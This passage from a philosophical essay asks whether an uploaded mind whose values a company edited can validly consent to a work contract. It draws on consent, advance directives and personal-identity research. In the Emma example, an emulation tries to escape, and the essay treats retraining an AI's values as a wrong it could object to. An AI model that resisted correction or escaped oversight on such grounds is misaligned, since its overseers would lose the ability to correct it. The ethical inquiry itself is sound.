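That argument is weaker for Mara's edited copy, because the copy has many desires. Bales allows that a mind with a wide range of desires, many of which it could give up, might serve people to some extent and still be autonomous. The company could say that it has kept nearly all of Mara. Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Disposable Comrade suggests a reply. They imagine AI soldiers who are as funny and compassionate as the humans beside them, and who talk as passionately about seeing their loved ones after the war. The one difference is that an AI soldier will always sacrifice itself to spare a human even a small risk. Its makers made that priority unchangeable, so it overrides the soldier's other plans when a grenade lands in the trench. Similarly, the edited copy loves Mara's sister but signs a contract that could keep it from ever spending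 time with her.

The argument about origin ought to be stronger for the edited copy, but Bales doesn't develop it that way. He considers only minds that come into existence wanting to serve. He notes that machine learning might brainwash an AI system if training changed desires it already had, but he sets this aside as a separate issue. Mara's copy raises that issue, because the company changed desires the copy already had.

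### Creating values and overwriting them

Creating a value settles what a mind will want before it has any view of its own, whereas overwriting one replaces what somebody already wants. The makers of Bales's servant disrespect a capacity to choose that nobody has yet used, while Mara's engineers overrode a choice that her unedited copy had already made. Unlike a launderer from the Person-o-Matic, who never had another life to prefer, the edited copy may also have lost something, because Mara's values favoured a life outside the company.

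The company might try to make its edits count as creating a mind rather than overwriting one by having its engineers finish editing the second upload before they run it. The copy would then wake for the first time already eager to serve, and no running mind would have lost a value. Petersen discusses a related case, in which a factory could program the same robot body as either a sculptor or a launderer. Someone might conclude that the launderer is worse off because it could have been a sculptor. Petersen answers that if the person were the body, then dismantling the unprogrammed body would harm a person, which he finds absurd. The company would like to treat Mara's scan as an unprogrammed body.

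An unprogrammed body has no wishes, but the scan of Mara records all of hers. The company needs the rest of the scan because it wants a worker with the skills and judgement that Mara took decades to acquire. To get them without her refusal, the engineers had to find what made her refuse and remove it. If the copy is still Mara, they did to her while she was unconscious what the psychologists did to Sally in her sleep. If the copy is a new person, they made a willing servant, but from Mara's mind and without asking her.

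The company would do better to say that the copy is somebody new, since it could then appeal to Petersen, but it would have to accept his conditions. His launderer may stop whenever she reasons herself out of her work, so the contract would need an exit clause, and the company could not reset the copy or edit it again. The company would still have to answer Bales and persuade a court that Mara had no claim over the use of her scan.

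In the original example, the company doesn't have even this defence, because its engineers ran each version and offered it the contract before altering it again. Each version that refused was a conscious person with an opinion, and the next edit removed that opinion. This doesn't automatically make the final copy's consent invalid. If a firm treats one applicant cruelly and then hires another, the second contract may be sound. But the company kept editing the applicant who had refused, and it has to rely on the result of those edits as its evidence of agreement.

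### Emma's consent and Mara's

Engineers may be unable to make a willing servant from nothing. Bradley and Saad raise this problem in their story of Emma, an emulation who starts with hardly any beliefs or desires. OpenMind, the fictional company that builds her, needs several million years of processing to bring her mind to a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million to make it coherent. After that, it makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief.

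OpenMind might compare Emma to Petersen's servants or to Sun Probe, which seem glad of the lives their makers gave them. Bradley and Saad doubt whether anyone should make those minds either. They also point out that those minds have their values from the beginning, whereas OpenMind can't write Emma's values in advance and has to train her. Emma begins almost as a new mind, with nothing to overwrite, but by the time she is a willing servant, OpenMind has overwritten many beliefs and goals she formed along the way. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the successors of today's language models, if there is a non-negligible chance that such systems will have interests of their own.

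They also deny that a happy result makes up for the process. They quote Schwitzgebel's remark that he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Any pleasure the finished Emma enjoys also does nothing for the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted. Likewise, the edited copy's gladness does not compensate the versions of Mara that refused.

OpenMind could try asking Emma to consent. Bradley and Saad's four objections to relying on her answer apply to Mara's copy with different force.

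Emma would have to agree to her training before it began, when there was hardly anyone to ask. Mara was a competent adult, and the company could have asked her unedited copy whether she agreed to the editing. Its failure to ask is therefore harder to excuse than OpenMind's. If the unedited copy had agreed, the company would also have avoided the objection, which was never possible for OpenMind.

The company doesn't have to deceive Mara's copy, so it can avoid the objection that Emma's consent is uninformed. The objection applies again if the company also tests the copy's loyalty with staged temptations, because these work only if the copy doesn't know they are staged. To avoid it, the company would have to finish the tests and disclose them before the copy signed.

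Bradley and Saad demand stronger evidence when the stakes are high, which is at least as hard for the company to provide as for OpenMind. A coherent Emma at first says she would rather leave the research centre, and she tries to escape. Mara's unedited copy gave a more specific answer by refusing the same contract that the edited copy signed. The two copies share almost all their memories, abilities and attachments, so the refusal is good evidence that the terms are bad for someone like them. It doesn't show that the edited copy is insincere or has misunderstood the contract.

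Emma's agreement may not outlast the next round of training. Mara's copy looks more stable, because the engineers could stop once it had signed and leave it with the same values for decades. But it remembers Mara's reasons for refusing, and after some dull years it might begin to find them persuasive again. The company could then edit it again, so a record of twenty years' steady agreement might leave out several changes of mind.

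## Comparing the edited copy with the stored scan

An inspector who doubts the company's record of agreement needs evidence the engineers haven't altered. The stored scan records the state of Mara's brain on one day, so the inspector can use it to prove that the edited copy's wish to serve came later. The scan can't show what Mara would have wanted after another ten years, and it can't refuse anything, because it is only a file until somebody runs it. The inspector therefore has to choose how to use the scan, and then decide how much any answer it provides should count against a copy that is content now.

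### Three ways to use the scan

The simplest procedure is to have a computer list every value that differs between the edited copy and the scan, without running either. The list would prove that somebody had altered the model and would show where, but it might not show what the changes meant. The company may be unable to explain them either, because engineers who work by trial and error don't have to understand what finally worked. After ten years in the job, the edited copy will also differ from the scan in many ways because of ordinary learning, so the inspector would need the version that the company saved on the day the engineers finished. Although the comparison doesn't require waking anyone, it does let a stranger search through a record of Mara's mind.

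The inspector could instead run an unedited copy and question it. The company has already asked an unedited copy to agree to the contract, and it refused. Nobody asked it about editing, so the inspector could ask whether it would have allowed the edits and what it thinks should happen to the edited copy. The answers would be weak evidence if the inspector could restart the scan until a copy gave a convenient one. In a fair procedure, the inspector would tell the copy the truth about its situation, let it think for some weeks, ask it more than once and publish every answer.

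This procedure creates another person. The new copy remembers lying down in the scanner, then wakes to be questioned about the contented edited copy. It will want to ring Mara's sister and get on with its life. It never agreed to exist as a witness, and if the inspector deletes it after it has given evidence, many people would call that killing. If the inspector keeps it running, somebody has to pay for the computer and work out what the copy is entitled to. *3. Uploading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a person's uploads should inherit and share her single vote and single set of rights. The rule would stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it would be a bad way to settle a dispute between copies, because the company could run fifty edited copies and leave the unedited one with one fifty-first of a vote. A commenter on the post pointed out that an owner could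 also switch off any copies that caused trouble.

The remaining procedure, mentioned earlier with the implant patients, is for the inspector to restore the edited copy's old values, leave its memories of the work in place, and ask again. The restored copy should be the best-informed witness, because it would know the job from having done it and would judge it as Mara would. If it said it would gladly go back, the company would have far better evidence than the signature.

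The edited copy will probably object to losing its values, though. The inspector could avoid this by duplicating the edited copy and restoring the old values only in the duplicate. The edited copy could then keep working, but there would again be a new person to look after, who might be horrified by what it remembered. Its evidence might also be hard to interpret, because a copy that has loved filing for ten years has happy memories of it, and nobody knows whether engineers could remove the love and leave an accurate memory of having felt it.

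All these procedures depend on an unaltered scan, but the company holds the file. An engineer who can edit a running copy can also edit the scan, perhaps just enough to make every "unedited" copy a little more agreeable. Mara could guard against this by having a fingerprint made on the day of the scan, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single number. If she left the code with a court, an inspector could check years later that the file was the same. The check wouldn't show that the scanner had recorded her accurately or stop the company from losing the file. An outside body could keep a second copy, but then two organisations would hold a mind that they could run, and "Lena" shows why that number should be small. If the scan left Mara alive, the inspector could also ask her whether the unedited copy's answers sound like hers.

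### What an unedited copy cannot know

The company could object that the unedited copy is a poor judge of a life it has never led. The best-known form of this worry comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), where Paul imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all done it, and they tell her that it is marvellous and that no human could understand. She can't work out whether she would like it, because she can't know what it is like until she has done it. She also can't rely on the vampires being pleased with their choice, because becoming a vampire changes what a person wants. Paul thinks that some real decisions, such as having a first child, are like this too.

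The edited copy's enthusiasm proves as little as the vampires' does. But the unedited copy can't claim to know that the edited life would feel bad, and it may well feel wonderful. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become, since they can't compare how the two lives would feel.

A person can refuse such an offer without having tried it. Mara might have no opinion about how pleasant the edited life is and still not want to become someone who belongs to a company. Her refusal would be reasonable even if every edited copy reported perfect happiness. Paul's argument does weaken the case for treating the unedited copy as an expert on whether the edited copy's life is going well. The copy with restored values would be a better witness on that, since it would have lived both lives.

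### The young Russian and his wife

Suppose the unedited copy says that the edited copy must not be allowed to sign. It isn't obvious that anyone should obey. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case where the earlier self does seem to have some authority. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who is left as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

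Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably believe her husband can't release her. She gave her word to the young man she loved, and she may feel that her middle-aged husband isn't entitled to speak for him.

Mara could have asked her sister for a similar promise before the scan. If the edited copy later asked the sister to witness its signature, she could refuse and feel she was keeping faith with Mara. If the company asks a judge to enforce the contract, the judge is in a similar position, because enforcement is also a kind of help the judge can withhold. But the Russian's wife promised only to refuse her consent. She didn't promise to lock her husband up or have a doctor restore his socialism, and Mara's sister would have no right to do the equivalent to the edited copy.

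The case looks different if the older man has learned, for example, that a moneylender holds the whole village's debts and will own the land within a year of the gift. The young man would have wanted to know that, and a wife who refused to listen would keep her promise but defeat its purpose. So it matters whether the later self changed his mind for a reason that the earlier self would have recognised as one. The edited copy has no such reason on the day it signs, because it knows nothing about the contract that the unedited copy didn't know when it refused.

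### Margo

The Russian case is about land, but medical ethics has a harder one, in which the earlier self's instructions would harm a contented person. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, repeatedly painted much the same picture, and seemed to like reading mysteries even though her place in the book jumped from day to day. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

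In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while she was still well, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She has since developed it, and now she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in having a life that is good as a whole by one's own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. She had such a view when she was competent, and on his account autonomy is the ability to shape one's life according to it. He concludes that respect for her autonomy supports following the document, however happy she is now.

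Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that people who write such documents often know very little about what dementia will be like for them. A competent patient can revise her instructions as she learns more, but Margo can't. Dresser also doubts that everybody cares about giving life a coherent shape as much as Dworkin supposes, and she thinks a decent society has good reason to protect the contented woman Margo has become.

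Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's description of the patients, arguing in 1999 that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things, which takes more than wanting them. Someone values an activity if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or if her self-respect depends on it. One of Jaworska's examples is a man who thought the games at his day centre were a waste of time and was proud to be helping a psychologist with his research. He couldn't have surveyed his whole life, but he had convictions about what was worth doing. Jaworska thinks these convictions are enough for others to take his present wishes seriously as his own and help him carry them out.

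By that standard the edited copy's wishes deserve a great deal of respect. It thinks it would be a terrible mistake to stop caring about the work, and unlike Margo it can survey its whole life. Dworkin's view therefore supports the unedited copy less than it first appears to. He sides with the earlier Margo because the later one has lost the capacity to judge her life, which the edited copy still has. If a competent person changes her mind, Dworkin follows the new decision. He would need another reason to side with Mara, such as the engineers' part in the change.

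Dresser and Jaworska don't help the company much either. Their concern for the present person is a good reason to leave the edited copy's values alone. But the contract binds the copy for as long as the copy runs, and in twenty years it may be sick of the job. If the present person's wishes take priority, the copy's wishes at that point must override the ones it had on signing day. The company wants the signing-day wishes to prevail, while denying that Mara's wishes could override the copy's.

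### A hundred small edits

A more scrupulous company might ask permission before every edit. Suppose engineers can score how much a copy values running its own life. The unedited copy scores 1, and a copy that scores 0 signs gladly. Suppose also that any copy will accept a change of up to 0.05 in its score and reject a larger one. The company makes 100 edits, each lowering the score by 0.01, and asks the current version's permission each time.

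| Edits so far | Score | Does the version just before accept it? | Does the unedited copy accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 0.00 | Yes | No |

The company gets sincere permission for each of the hundred edits. The unedited copy would accept the first five versions and reject the other ninety-five, the last of which is twenty times as far from it as it would tolerate. These responses are consistent, because a person who accepts one small change, and is changed by it into someone who accepts another, has not accepted both together.

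One remedy is to make the company disclose its plan. If every version were told that the final score would be 0, the unedited copy would refuse the first edit, and the score would never fall to 0.05, the level at which a version would stop refusing. The company could evade this rule by having no plan and deciding each month to make one more small improvement. A limit on the total distance from the stored scan would stop the company after the fifth edit, whatever its intentions.

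The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point with a joke in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer. He would accept a million for a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. On reflection he might decide to take five such pills and stop. But the Gandhi who then decides about a sixth has only 95% of the original pacifism and minds a little less. If every version is comfortable with losing another 5%, he ends up rampaging through Delhi. Alexander's remedy is a fence, an arbitrary line that Gandhi commits to defending. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. He needs the friend because the 95% Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%.

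Whoever holds the fingerprint of Mara's scan could do what the friend does in the story. The story is also a reason not to ban every edit, since the original Gandhi benefits from taking his five pills. But a limit of this kind would need to be set carefully, because Mara has many values, and if the company shifted a hundred of them by 0.05 each, the result might be somebody she would hardly recognise.

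Chalmers uses a similar series to argue that people could survive uploading. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that works exactly the same way, and after 100 months the whole brain is artificial. No single replacement seems to end his life. If Dave is the same person after each month as before it, then he is the same person at the end, because identity is transitive (if a is b, and b is c, then a is c). Acceptance is not transitive, so the hundredth version of Mara's copy might be the same person as the first and still have wishes the first would reject. Even if a company proved that the edited copy was Mara, it would not have shown that she had agreed.

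### Which changes people think alter the self

A court might want to know whether an edit had altered something central to Mara or something superficial. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies of which mental changes American participants thought mattered most to a person's identity. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Some read that his mind was unchanged, and others that he had lost the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his life, his desires or his moral conscience. They rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 if nothing had changed, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

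Another of the studies comes close to clean editing. In it, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait and affected nothing else, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. The average rating was 60.7% for moral traits, 51.8% for personality, 40.4% for desires and 39.2% for memories. Among the individual items relevant to Mara, losing empathy for other people's suffering was rated 64.3%, losing one's industriousness 50.5%, and losing the wish to be a doctor 35.5%.

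The finding seems solid. FORRT's catalogue entry *The essential moral self* lists one replication, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and marks it successful. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes a follow-up by Strohminger and Nichols on how relatives saw people with dementia and other neurodegenerative diseases. According to *Putting your money where your self is*, changes in a patient's morality strongly determined how much the patient's identity seemed to have changed.

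If the engineers had removed Mara's conscience, most people would probably have felt that she was gone. A wish to work for nothing seems more like a job preference, so they might well say that a copy edited to have it was still Mara. The company could make a very profitable edit without changing any trait the public considers central to who someone is.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that such studies measure how similar a person is to his former self, not whether he is the same person. Identical twins can be very alike and still be two people. A man who loses his conscience in an accident seems like a different person, yet nobody thinks his debts are cancelled. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this objection by asking about duties. They told 290 participants that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger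 and someone close to them. When the swap caused no mental change, 76% picked the patient with the loved one's brain as the real loved one. That fell to 63% if both patients had lost their memories and 51% if both had lost their consciences. Participants then heard that there was a cure for only one patient. Most chose to save the one with the loved one's brain, but more people chose to save neither when the patients had no conscience. Everett and colleagues think people are judging something like identity. Another explanation is that a person with no conscience seems less worth saving, whoever he is.

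Related experiments give a court more reason to be careful. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people who had changed and asked whether the change came from the person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of them, or from a "surface self" learned from others. The first study had 130 participants and used four good changes, such as giving up alcohol, four bad ones, and four neutral ones, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants tended to attribute the good changes to the true self. In a second study, with 201 participants, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes came from the true self, and each group was more likely to choose the changes it approved of.

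In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, participants traced 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The effect was about half as large as in the original study and did not hold in some of the stories. When a boss changed, for example, participants were more likely to see his true self in the change for the worse. The political effect was much larger than in the original. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 6.11 and changes in a conservative direction 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63.

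Many people will say that the real Mara would never sign such a contract. These results suggest that they say it partly because they think she would be right not to. An executive who admires loyalty and hard work might sincerely think the engineers brought out the best in her. Neither the executive nor the people who disagree have learned anything about Mara by looking at her true self, so a judge should be wary of using the idea of a true self to settle the case. The stories also left out the main thing to explain about the edited copy, which is that somebody else caused the change on purpose and for profit.

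### When the earlier self is a poor judge

Many people at eighteen would be appalled by who they become by fifty. A young punk might refuse to become a tax adviser, but we would still treat the tax adviser's contracts as valid. Some ordinary changes also go deep. In the last of their studies, Strohminger and Nichols asked people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years. On average, participants thought that becoming forgiving would alter the friend's true self by 61.9%, and becoming racist by 74.1%. Heiphetz (2018) reports that adults in an earlier study by Kevin Tobia thought fictional characters' identities changed more when the characters became worse than when they became better. If rejection by an earlier self cancelled consent, many people over forty could not consent to anything.

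So the unedited copy's disapproval is not enough to show that the edited copy's consent was manufactured. An ordinary life may include the same series of changes as the hundred edits, with each self content to become the next and the first dismayed by the last. As with the parents and engineers, the difference lies in what caused the changes. The scan alone can't show this, because it records what Mara was like at the start, not how the copy changed afterwards. The inspector would also need the company's log of edits, and a law requiring companies to keep these logs might do more good than one requiring them to keep scans. Any limit on how far a copy may differ from its scan should count only changes made by editing, or it would forbid the copy to grow up.

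The scan also preserves any psychological harm the original had already suffered. Suppose that Mara's father had beaten her into believing she deserved nothing, and that her unedited copy signed the contract at once. All three procedures would clear the company, since no one had edited the copy. Suppose instead that a well-meaning engineer secretly gave a copy of Mara an ordinary amount of self-respect. The comparison would show a large change, and an unedited copy might be shocked by what it saw as arrogance. Comparing a copy with the scan can reveal interference after the scan was made, but it can't show that the original's mind was healthy before then.

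An inspector who suspects that hardship has shaped the unedited copy's answer can run the copy in better conditions for a year and then ask again, as one might with a contented copy from an empty office. The extra year costs more and makes the copy even more plainly a person with a life of its own. It matters most if the unedited copy says yes. Mara's refusal might also come from a bad experience, perhaps with an employer who cheated her. A patient company could try to win her trust, but her refusal counts even if it is unwise.

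### If the copy is somebody else

In these arguments the unedited copy has spoken as if the edited copy's life partly concerned it. That may be a mistake, because the two may be different people. Chalmers explains the main theories of personal identity using another version of Dave, whose brain survives while a computer runs a copy of it. On biological theories, a person survives only if her living brain or body does, so neither of Mara's copies is Mara. On psychological theories, she survives through continuing memories and connected mental states, so both copies have a good claim to be her. But they can't both be identical to her, because they are not identical to each other.

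Some philosophers say that a person continues as whatever is most closely related to her. On this view, if the scan destroyed Mara's brain, she would be the unedited copy while it was running. If the company deleted that copy, the edited one would presumably become Mara, and it would stop being Mara if an inspector started another unedited copy. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on things outside her in this way. It would be just as odd for the edited copy's signature to become Mara's consent because somebody had deleted the unedited copy.

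Chalmers thinks the best reply for those who hope to survive uploading comes from Parfit, who thought a person could divide into two successors. She would be identical to neither but would survive as both, and that survival would be what mattered. On this view Mara survives as both copies, and neither can sign or refuse for the other. Chalmers is unsure which theory is right. In the 2009 survey of professional philosophers he cites, 34% leaned towards a psychological theory and 17% towards a biological one, so a judge could not expect agreement soon.

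If the edited copy is somebody else, the unedited copy's refusal doesn't cancel the edited copy's signature. By the same reasoning, no general permission that Mara signed before the scan could commit the edited copy to anything, so the company would lose the protection it had hoped to get from her paperwork. The unedited copy could still complain on its own behalf that the company had used a record of its mind to make a servant. And the inspector could still use the scan to show which objections the engineers had removed from the original mind.
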